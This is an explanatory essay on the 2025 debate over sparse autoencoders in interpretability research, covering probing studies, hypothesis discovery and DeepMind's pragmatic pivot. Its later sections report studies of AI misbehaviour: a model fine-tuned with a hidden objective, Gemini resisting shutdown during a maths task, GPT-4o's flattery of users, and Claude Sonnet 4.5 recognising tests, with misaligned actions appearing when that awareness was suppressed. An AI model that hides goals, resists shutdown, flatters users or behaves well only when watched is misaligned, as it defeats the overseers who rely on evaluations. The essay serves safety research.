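Tom McGrath of Goodfire had started the exchange by saying the decision confused him. He cared about interpreting models, not about any particular method, and he thought unsupervised learning (training without labels) was the only way to learn something new from a model. Nanda answered that people had originally had much more ambitious hopes for SAEs, which were that they would find things nobody was looking for, represent each concept crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising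 for finding the unexpected, but he considered that a weaker claim on its own and said his team had tested the other claims.

### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Marks denied that the team had tested SAEs. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split a model's activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, he thought, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe.

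For example, suppose every harmful prompt in the training data is about explosives or hacking, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each. A probe on those two latents will fit the training data but miss a request for help with fraud, even though the latents are correct. A dense probe might pick up a fainter signal that all harmful requests share.

Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this in their post, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that the best possible SAE should do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

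But Marks's objection applies to only part of the experiment. The team had also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions. A perfect SAE would return every activation unchanged, so these probes would have done as well as probes trained on the original activations. They did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which counts against the SAEs. Marks said he was criticising only experiments that restrict a probe to a few latents and do nothing else. He thought it would be fair to test probes after a person had decided which latents to allow or forbid, as in SHIFT.

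A similar argument came up under Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post that accompanied their larger study. Demian Till imagined an ideal SAE that finds every feature at a layer in its simplest form, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent. Researchers with such an SAE for every part of a model could basically work out how the model operates. Till wasn't sure that it would do well in the probing study, for these reasons:

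- The study used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent the relevant concept only at some other layer.
- The model may not represent the concept as a direction at any layer. One task was to tell whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first, and Till doubted that Gemma 2 9B keeps track of this unless someone asks it to.
- The concept may be made of many simple features. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, so if a concept were the sum of 1,000 equally important features, a probe could use at most 13% of them.

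In all these cases, a baseline could still do fairly well by combining many weak cues. Till therefore thought the results gave little evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders are for tasks such as tracing circuits, where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

The commenter who replied agreed that the results were not very important for anyone who only wanted to discover features. They added that SAEs might be faithfully capturing the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, but that this would still make them much less useful in practice. Till answered that using one layer was unfair even as a test of probing, and suggested giving every method a choice of layers, which nobody in the exchange had tried. The other commenter agreed that using a single layer somewhat favoured the baselines, but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference.

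Till and Marks were right that a perfect SAE could fail these tests, so failing them is weak evidence that an SAE has missed the model's features. Failure is much stronger evidence against building a detector from a few latents. Kantamneni and Engels set out to answer that practical question, and they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also thought it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious future version of SAEs, as long as nobody confused this with believing that the current ones were great.

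### Was the ordinary probe bound to win?

One commenter on the DeepMind post thought the comparison with linear probes was unfair because the team began with a human concept and looked for it inside the model, which is what a linear probe is trained to do. An SAE loses some of the activation, so its latents contain less information than the activation. The commenter also reasoned that, because SAEs are basically linear, an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper defending SAEs, also attributes the poor probing results to the lost information.

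The part about information is correct, but it doesn't follow that the linear probe must win, because a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation. Suppose one coordinate *x* runs from −1 for very sad text to 1 for very happy text, and the task is to detect strong emotion of either kind. A linear probe on *x* can flag one end of the scale but not both. An SAE with a latent for each end makes the task easy, because

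$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

More information can also hurt a dense probe, which can use it to learn misleading cues. For this reason, DeepMind's team had expected dense probes to do worse on unfamiliar data, though it had never expected SAE probes to win on familiar data. In Fomin's later tests on datasets left out of training, SAE probes beat dense ones on Gemma 3 27B. The commenter's argument is sound when clean examples are plentiful and the test data come from the same source as the training data, and the commenter had assumed clean data.

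The same commenter suggested that the model may have no concept of harmful intent as the benchmarks define it, only a similar one, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", and that the SAE might have found this concept instead. A latent for it would agree with the benchmark on nearly all the training prompts but make errors on unfamiliar ones. On this view, interpretability researchers should still want to know about the model's own concept, because it better predicts what the model will do. The commenter therefore proposed predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, from activations partway through the prompt.

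Using the model's refusals as labels would stop penalising SAEs for differences between the model's concepts and the benchmark's. But researchers could train a dense probe on those refusals too, so SAEs would still have to be compared with one. The SAE would have an advantage only if the model's decision depended on a few latents.

### When a simpler method wins

Nanda replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs, and that he found it awkward to announce this overall change of view alongside a single study. He still considered the size of the gap evidence against SAEs, whether it arose because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad. If the case for SAEs is a practical one, he argued, they should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

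Marks agreed that many of these were good reasons to doubt SAEs, but thought some counted against interpretability as a whole. In Marks's view, poor reconstruction and unclear latents are faults of SAEs, but when an ordinary classifier beats an SAE at classification, it shows that the task needed less interpretability than people had thought. Marks didn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if researchers only use its output and never examine the direction it has learned.

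He had lowered his own expectations after three results in which simple baselines matched methods based on SAEs:

| What the SAE had done | The baseline that also worked | Where Marks thought the credit should go |
|---|---|---|
| Helped investigators find a model's hidden objective | Searching the training data by meaning | Away from interpretability, almost entirely |
| Found misleading cues in datasets | Examining what a linear probe responds to | Mostly to another interpretability method |
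| Removed gender bias from a classifier (SHIFT) | Deleting gendered words | He gave no separate verdict |

Marks's argument is an odd defence of SAEs, since anyone who accepts it should be less pessimistic about SAEs relative to other interpretability methods but more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole. Conmy agreed with most of what Marks wrote. He had already become less hopeful about interpretability in general and had moved to other work on model internals and to evaluations. He also thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort put into them, and he included Anthropic's new cross-layer transcoders in that judgement. In these, each latent reads from one layer and helps to imitate the layers after it. He called the transcoder work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would directly help with safety.

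That summer, Potts (2025) made a similar concession in a broader defence of the field, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He listed several cases in which studying a model's internals had led to better models, but could not name a clear success for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

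### SAEs as a kind of clustering

In the comments, Rajamanoharan called SAEs a "pretty neat" unsupervised technique for making partial sense of activations. He thought they belonged with methods such as clustering, which sorts data into groups without predefined categories. He no longer expected SAEs to find the directions a model actually uses.

Rajamanoharan thought that SAEs were hit and miss but useful for a first look, and that once researchers had a hypothesis, a supervised method would probably serve them better. Similarly, a supermarket that clusters its customers' receipts might find a group of new parents, split pensioners into two groups for no clear reason, and miss students altogether. It can learn from these groups without believing they are the true kinds of shopper, but to send vouchers to new parents, it would do better to train a classifier on examples of them.

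On this view, absorption and unstable latents are unsurprising, since clustering programs often draw strange boundaries. But it also means SAEs should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses. Rajamanoharan wasn't sure that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs and don't require training a large SAE first. In his experience, black-box methods often explained a model's behaviour well enough. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing because black-box methods might stop being good enough.

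Marks agreed with most of this and said it had made clear to him that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, which needs an exhaustive and very accurate account of a model. He thought those people probably did have to change their minds a good deal. He had long doubted, though, that an exhaustive account would be worth much more than a rough one. He wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful".

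DeepMind's tests relied on much the same reasoning and are open to the same objection, that some guarantees are of little use until they are nearly complete. Marks could accept that objection more easily than most because he wasn't counting on such a guarantee.

### Overseeing a model when the data can't decide

Marks also disagreed with Rajamanoharan and Nanda about what interpretability is for. He estimated that perhaps 35% of its expected value lay in finding problems that nobody had anticipated, but he had the impression that they put nearly all of it there. He thought most of the value lay in checking how a model reaches its answers when researchers have no data to separate good reasoning from bad.

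He had set out the problem the year before in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers *f* and *g* are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs *D* if

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

Suppose one classifier, *f*, labels statements by whether they are true, and another, *g*, labels them by whether clever people believe them. The two always agree on easy statements. If researchers can label only easy statements, they have to examine the classifier's internals to tell which one they have trained, because the outputs will match however many easy statements they collect.

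Marks gave SHIFT as an example of how to do so. It used biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier for gender would have given the same answers as one for profession. But 55 of the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's answers related to gender, which revealed that it was using gender as a cue. Marks later said he wasn't sure interpretability was needed to discover such a cue, but he was impressed that researchers could remove it without any examples labelled for gender. He admitted that the success of deleting gendered words had made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he didn't think it affected the argument that interpretability could solve problems of this kind.

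One reader of the earlier post suspected that SHIFT had used separating data after all, because the SAE and its labels came from general text, which includes female professors. Marks expected the biographies alone would have been enough, since anyone can recognise a latent that fires on female pronouns. The biographies can't rule out a latent that fires on female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he considered that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". He granted that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

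In the March 2025 thread, a commenter asked whether the problem would ever arise in practice. The commenter expected that researchers could create the missing data if they put in as much effort as interpretability takes, which is a great deal. This is plainly right for the biographies, because researchers could find some female professors. They could also partly separate truth from popular belief by collecting questions that most people get wrong but specialists can answer, since a model that repeats popular beliefs would get those questions wrong.

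No such data exist for questions that even specialists can't answer, so Marks's case is strongest there. But *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* predicts that the SHIFT procedure would fail completely on the truth example. A latent for "true" and one for "true according to smart humans" would fire on mostly the same texts, so researchers who label latents by reading those texts could not tell them apart. Marks hoped to solve this by working out what each latent does in the model's circuits. Until somebody manages that, SAEs can't do the job Marks describes where it would matter most.

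Marks had complained that researchers were choosing tasks badly, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan asked him for suggestions. He responded with two posts. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argued that using an insight to solve a problem nobody else can solve is evidence that the insight is real, even if the problem is a toy one. Casper had asked for the same kind of evidence but gave much less credit for toy problems. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks added that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. By that rule, detecting harmful requests was a poor test of sparse autoencoders, because people can label thousands of such requests.

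### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues turned the point about discovery into a general defence, which appeared in June 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They observed that SAEs had lost to baselines on tasks where a researcher names a concept, such as dogs, flattery or biosecurity, and the method has to detect, add or remove it. SAEs had succeeded on tasks where the method has to find the concepts, such as working out what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. They argued that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones.

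Defenders had good reasons to expect SAEs to be more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for working with known ones. Someone who can name a concept can collect examples and train a probe, or tell the model to write about it. Someone who doesn't yet know what to look for can't do either. Unreliable latents are also less of a problem in discovery. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can mark which headlines mention protests and count the clicks, without using the SAE again. The latent would still have given them the right idea if it had missed a third of those headlines, whereas an alarm that missed a third of attacks would do its job badly.

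This check catches false suggestions but not omissions. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, the researchers never get a suggestion to check. That may not matter much in a study of headlines, where one good finding is worth having, but it matters more in a search for dangerous behaviour, especially since SAEs tend to miss rare concepts.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a modest sense, counting a concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks on headlines. Early hopes for SAEs included finding concepts nobody had thought of, like the method one small network used for modular addition. Success with headlines gives little support to that hope.

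The division between known and unknown concepts is not clear-cut. Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and some of them had developed one of the two main successes they cited. They also acknowledged a growing number of good results with known concepts, and didn't rule out SAEs becoming useful there. They expected some readers to object that the most important problems involve known concepts, and answered that many fields have important questions involving unknown ones. The objection has some force for AI safety, because people can already name concepts such as deception and help with weapons.

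Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability methods, argues in *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* that recent evaluations may have underestimated SAEs in real use because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little difference between training and test data. That description fits the main results of Kantamneni and colleagues, but SAE probes also did worse than baseline methods when the team tried wrong labels and unfamiliar data, and in DeepMind's experiment, which was designed entirely around unfamiliar data.

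### Who had changed their mind?

The people in these exchanges had started from different hopes, so the same results cost them different amounts:

| | Gave up or lowered | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | A crisp and complete breakdown of activations | Finding the unexpected; debugging strange behaviour |
| Rajamanoharan | Finding the directions a model truly uses | A first look at a model or dataset |
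| Conmy | Confidence in interpretability generally | Work on model internals and evaluations |
| Kantamneni and Engels | Better probes when data are scarce or poor | Quick inspection of datasets; possible future SAEs |
| Marks | Confidence that SHIFT will work on harder problems | Oversight without separating data |

McGrath and Peng and colleagues conceded little, because they cared most about learning something new from a model, and the negative results had hardly tested that. Nanda also valued discovery, and said it accounted for most of the best uses of SAEs. He leaned towards making it the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

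To show that he wasn't lowering his standards after the fact, Marks quoted a private message he had sent to Nanda after the SHIFT paper came out. In it, he said he had picked the project by asking what researchers could do with small amounts of insight into a model. In April 2024 he had said that a rough understanding of models might be enough for safety applications. This supports his claim that he never relied on a complete list of features. It also makes it harder for him than for others to ask for patience, since he expected imprecise tools to be useful already.

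## What have sparse autoencoders proved useful for?

By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had deprioritised SAE research held much the same view as Peng and colleagues. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but advised anyone who already knows what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but said they did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when he roughly knew the concept he wanted.

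Discovery is harder to score than detection, because almost any method will suggest something true about a large enough body of text. It helps to ask whether a finding is still supported when someone tests it without the SAE, and whether a method that takes less work would also have found it.

### Faults in a dataset

In DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent, sparse autoencoders had one modest success, which was helping the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions.

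Smith and colleagues at DeepMind weren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults with an ordinary probe, but the DeepMind team did not report trying that on its own data. Counting how often each token occurs in the two sets would probably have worked too, since a question mark that appears in only one set is easy to spot. Counting would help less with faults like the incorrect grammar labels in CoLA, which can't be detected from any single token.

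A team can use one model's SAEs to find faults in a dataset meant for another model, because the faults are in the data. Smith and colleagues suggested running a dataset through a smaller model that already has SAEs before using the dataset on a larger model. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier because it includes SAEs that DeepMind has already trained for some very small models.

### What makes people click on a headline?

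The best-tested discoveries are about text, not the inside of a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a text that predict some outcome. They used restaurant reviews with star ratings, speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress, and headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article.

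Their SAE was small, with about a thousand latents. They trained it on embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises a whole text. A regression then selected the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome, and a language model described the texts that activated each one. Each description served as a hypothesis, for instance that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

A description never matches its latent perfectly, so the researchers worked out how much a mismatch can matter. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

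$$S(\text{description}) \;\geq\; S(\text{latent}) - \frac{1-r}{q}$$

Here *r* is how often the latent fires when the description applies or how often the description applies when the latent fires, whichever is lower. The quantity *q* is the share of texts on which the latent doesn't fire or the share to which the description doesn't apply, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a latent fires on 10% of headlines, and those headlines beat their rivals 70% of the time, while other headlines win 48% of the time, so the latent's *S* is 0.22. If the description also applies to 10% of headlines and *r* is 0.9, the description's *S* must be at least 0.22 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If *r* is only 0.8, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero, and someone would have to check whether the description is still a good predictor, which it might be.

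Movva and colleagues did check. They had a language model mark which held-out texts fitted each description, without using the SAE again. They then counted how many of the 20 descriptions were significant predictors when all 20 were in the same regression, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing so many at once:

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
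|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam: train a small network to predict the outcome, then describe its units | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic: sort the texts into topics | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC: ask a language model for hypotheses | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The SAE clearly outperformed simpler methods, including one that costs less. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 texts, while the SAE could use all 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speeches. But all the methods had the full set of headlines, and the SAE's lead was largest on that dataset. HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted star ratings slightly better than the SAE's did, though some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses nearly restated the question, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal.

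The method also added to the findings of a well-known study of the same speeches, which had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. When Movva and colleagues added 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of their method, the AUC rose to 0.74.

They tested for omissions with Wikipedia articles that people had already sorted by topic, so the right answers were known. The SAE method identified two of the five topics exactly and got the other three slightly too narrow or too broad. For example, its answer was New York highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast. None of the baselines came as close.

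Individually, the headline hypotheses were weak predictors, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. A statistically significant hypothesis can also be uninteresting. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can compare texts within a chosen condition, such as a policy area. One of its results is that Republicans more often request unanimous consent for Senate procedures, which may have more to do with which party controlled the Senate than with what either party believes.

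Social scientists have started to build on the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using an SAE to generate many candidate concepts and then testing them all statistically. These uses only require an SAE to sort texts usefully, which fits Rajamanoharan's description of SAEs as a relative of clustering. They don't show that SAEs find the concepts a language model computes with.

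Safety researchers can use the same approach on text that models write or learn from. *Towards Data-Centric Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that having language models read such text is hard to scale, and that an SAE gives researchers many hypotheses to search. Peng and colleagues describe an analysis of human ratings used to train chatbots, in which SAEs showed that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to give lower ratings to responses that emphasized environmental sustainability. A company would want to know this before training on the ratings. Peng and colleagues don't report whether a simpler method would have found it.

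### Names a model recognises

Researchers have also used SAEs to learn about language models themselves. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why models sometimes make up facts about people and things they have no information on. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got everything wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

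They then looked for latents that fired on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. A latent that fired on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 for players. Each latent's overall score was its lowest score across the four categories, which ruled out latents that only worked for, say, cities. The best latent for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan" and on a non-existent film, "20 Angry Men", but not on "Michael Jordan".

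To test whether these latents affected behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer almost every time. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also found a likely mechanism in some attention heads that retrieve facts from a name's last token. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to that token.

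In their main experiments, Ferrando and colleagues compared these latents only with random latents and random directions, not with a linear probe or a difference in means. Either would have been easy to compute, because they had already sorted the names into known and unknown. Earlier researchers had also shown that probes on a name's activations could help predict whether a model would answer questions about it correctly. In this respect the study looks more like work on a known concept than a search for an unknown one.

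The link to refusal is better evidence of discovery. Google DeepMind's team pointed out that there are many ways to find a direction that interferes with a model saying "I don't know", but that this search did not involve refusal. The SAEs were also trained on the base model, before the training that teaches a chat model to decline questions about unknown names. A difference in means might have revealed the same link, but only if someone had thought to compare known and unknown names, as Ferrando and colleagues did.

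They also looked for signs that a chat model was about to give a wrong answer. The best latent in Gemma 2B activated on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. The result is a clue to how the model represents uncertainty, but the latent would be a poor way to detect wrong answers. The study's main results don't compare it with a probe.

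### Planning a rhyme

Transcoders are better suited than SAEs to explaining how a model gets from one step to the next, because they imitate what layers compute. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace which latents led to a particular output. Peng and colleagues describe one example, a couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the model finished the second with "starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the model had written the first line. Experiments in which the researchers intervened on the model also supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme in advance, rather than improvising the second line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

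Another example is how a model added 36 and 59. One set of latents tracked the rough size of the numbers, about 40 plus about 50, while another computed that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. This method would be hard to guess in advance, so Peng and colleagues count it as discovery.

The rhyme example depends on a precise latent. If the "rabbit" latent had fired on every animal, the researchers could not have told whether the model had already chosen the word. A probe for the coming rhyme would be a natural check once someone suspects planning, but it wouldn't explain how the model gets from the plan to the finished line. Peng and colleagues don't mention anyone trying a simpler method on either example.

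Rajamanoharan liked this work partly because it didn't assume that the latents were the model's true units. The researchers pruned very large graphs of connections and accepted that a person might have to adjust the results by hand. Google DeepMind later counted implicit planning among the field's real discoveries. It also advised researchers who already have trained transcoders and can easily trace circuits to treat circuit tracing as a standard tool. Researchers without transcoders would have to train them first.

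### Looking for a hidden objective

The audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to the problem that safety researchers care about. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers try to find the goal without being told what it was. DeepMind's team lists extracting a hidden goal among the proven uses of SAEs, and praised the audit because it directly tests whether people can work out what is going on in a model.

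The investigators could also search the training data by meaning (semantic search), which Marks considered a good baseline. Someone who suspects that a model has learned something odd about AI systems can search for documents on that subject without studying the model's activations.

DeepMind's team thought the set-up made the search easier than it would be in reality. A small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful approaches "amounted to a fancy semantic search". The team thought it very unclear whether these approaches would work on a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident. An SAE might have more of an advantage with such a model if no training document states the goal, or when investigators have a model but not its training data.

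Reading what a model writes is another simple way to generate hypotheses. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down in the middle of a maths task, they started by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt to clarify that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation there because the simplest method had worked.

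### Did SAEs help with Claude Sonnet 4.5?

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release in 2025, the model did nothing wrong in several tests. But it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might not have behaved as well elsewhere. DeepMind's team and Nanda both used this case to argue for simple methods. By their account, Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

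Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* makes greater use of SAEs. The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot from the model's later training and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On honeypots, which are prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, the latent for "fake or suspicious content" increased most. Latents for machine-generated text, fiction, and AI safety and its online community also increased on some tests. The lists of top latents also contained plenty of noise, including latents for word fragments and for colons in data files. People had rewritten the labels of the four latents that Anthropic highlighted.

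In over 80% of the honeypots, the model already wrote that it was being tested, so the SAE didn't reveal that it recognised tests. Anthropic also studied this without an SAE. A model computes a score for every possible next token. The researchers took the difference between the new model's scores and an older model's and added it to the new model's scores, which exaggerates whatever has changed. With these adjusted scores, the model more often wrote that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its response.

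The SAE provided evidence about what happened in the model before it wrote anything. On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the latents on the prompts alone, so the increase couldn't come only from the model's own remarks about being tested. They also noticed that a latent for self-reflection had become less active when people asked the model for its opinions. This suggested that training may have made the model less reflective about itself, a side effect that people might not think to test for.

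The researchers then tried to suppress the model's awareness of tests by subtracting 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, including the four above, and the other four were vectors from contrasting prompts. For one of these vectors, the researchers subtracted the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They had found some of the other six latents by checking which latents pointed in similar directions to the contrasting-prompt vectors, so the simple method had helped to choose the latents.

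| Test | How often the model said it was a test | Misaligned actions | With a direction subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8% that DeepMind quoted is therefore the highest result among 14 directions on one test. Most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. The effect seems real, because subtracting ten random latents led to no misaligned actions. But Anthropic did not conclude that the model had been behaving well only to pass the test. Recognising a test might remind the model of its principles, and its behaviour under steering was still no worse than Sonnet 4's. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed test awareness with good behaviour, or that steering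 had damaged the model's reasoning.

In its written account, Anthropic doesn't claim that vectors from contrasting prompts beat SAE latents. In a separate set of longer, automated audits, it singled out one direction of each type for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. The experiment wasn't designed to rank the two types, since the researchers set their strengths in different ways and tuned them by trial and error. Even a tie would be a poor result for SAEs, because a contrast vector takes only two sentences and a subtraction, while an SAE first has to be trained on a very large model. DeepMind's team admitted that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this sort of steering easier.

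Simpler methods don't always beat SAEs at detecting known concepts. DeepMind's team called work by Nguyen and colleagues an interesting counterpoint. In that work, SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, such as names and addresses, although the simpler method did better when the data were only in English.

Anthropic used both kinds of direction again for Claude Opus 4.5, its next large model. Tim Hua, who had worked on a similar steering project, reviewed the results on the Alignment Forum. Steering again made the model mention tests less often, but it had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had stopped training the model on prompts that resembled its honeypots, and Hua guessed that the model now relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

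Hua wanted Anthropic to steer at several layers until the model stopped mentioning tests, which would make him somewhat more confident that it wasn't silently recognising them. A commenter objected that steering could instead make the model less willing to say controversial things, so that it stopped mentioning tests but still recognised them. Hua still expected steering to reduce both spoken and unspoken awareness, especially with vectors built from contrasting prompts.

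## Should researchers still try to understand whole networks?

Researchers could conclude from the negative results that SAEs were a poor tool for taking a network apart and someone would build a better one, or that taking a whole network apart was too much to hope for and a better tool wouldn't help much. In March 2025 they argued mostly about the tool, but by the end of the year they were arguing about whether the goal was realistic.

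### From the method to the goal

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Several of the eight authors had criticised or tested SAEs before. Lewis Smith had doubted the strong feature hypothesis, Bilal Chughtai had co-written the "doomed" post, and Josh Engels had run the probing study with Subhash Kantamneni.

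Neel Nanda, the first author, had changed his mind in stages. In early 2023 he said the field lacked useful tools because researchers first had to understand superposition. In March 2025 he gave up hope that SAEs would break activations down crisply and completely, but his doubts were about that one method, and he leaned towards making discovery the field's central aim. In December, his team listed superposition, especially across several layers, as the first reason near-complete reverse-engineering felt far out of reach. In a talk the next day, Nanda's first case study for his new approach was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the researchers had only a rough idea of what the model was doing.

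The Google DeepMind post gives other reasons. Dictionary learning leaves a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Models now produce long chains of reasoning and use other software as they work, so explaining how a model computes one token explains only a little of what it does. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others partly take over its job, which makes the component look less important than it is. Some researchers train models to be easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the largest models.

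The team called the ambitious work one bet among several and didn't say it should stop, but thought that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on safety problems in current models. This is partly because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, arrives in two to five. It accepted that people who are confident AGI is much further off won't feel the same urgency, but thought they would still learn faster with regular feedback.

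### What the team regretted about its SAE work

Google DeepMind's researchers used their own work on SAEs as an example of research without enough feedback. They had hoped SAEs would give them a readable version of any activation, and spent much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed activations better at a given level of sparsity. They now thought they had made "significant tactical errors". They felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on a one-layer model.

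Critics complained that researchers had been reducing SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how to interpret it. An SAE with no error would be a major success, but if a new design cuts the unexplained share of the variance from 25% to 20%, nobody can say whether 20% is low enough to audit a model, or whether that 20% contains the part that matters. Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark partly supports this complaint, since better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on other measures.

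The team said it had learned far more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent, where it made a falsifiable prediction that turned out to be mostly wrong. That test helped the team decide where to spend its time, but it didn't show what was wrong with SAEs.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind's team proposed that a project should start from a "North Star", a stepping stone towards AGI going well, and then choose a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models. In one example, the wider aim is to find out how well aligned future models are. The North Star is for models to act the same whether or not someone is testing them, which this aim requires. The proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently when tested and suppress that behaviour. It is hard to check that the intervention has removed the model's awareness of the test and hasn't changed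 its behaviour in some other way.

A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal. Many tasks would fail this test. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every model that lies without writing down its intention. The team advised researchers to keep looking for gaps between the task and the real goal, and to change the task when they find one.

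The team also recommended that researchers start with the simplest methods (prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning) and develop new ones only after these have failed. Much of the work on SAEs had happened in the opposite order, with researchers building large SAEs first and making careful comparisons later.

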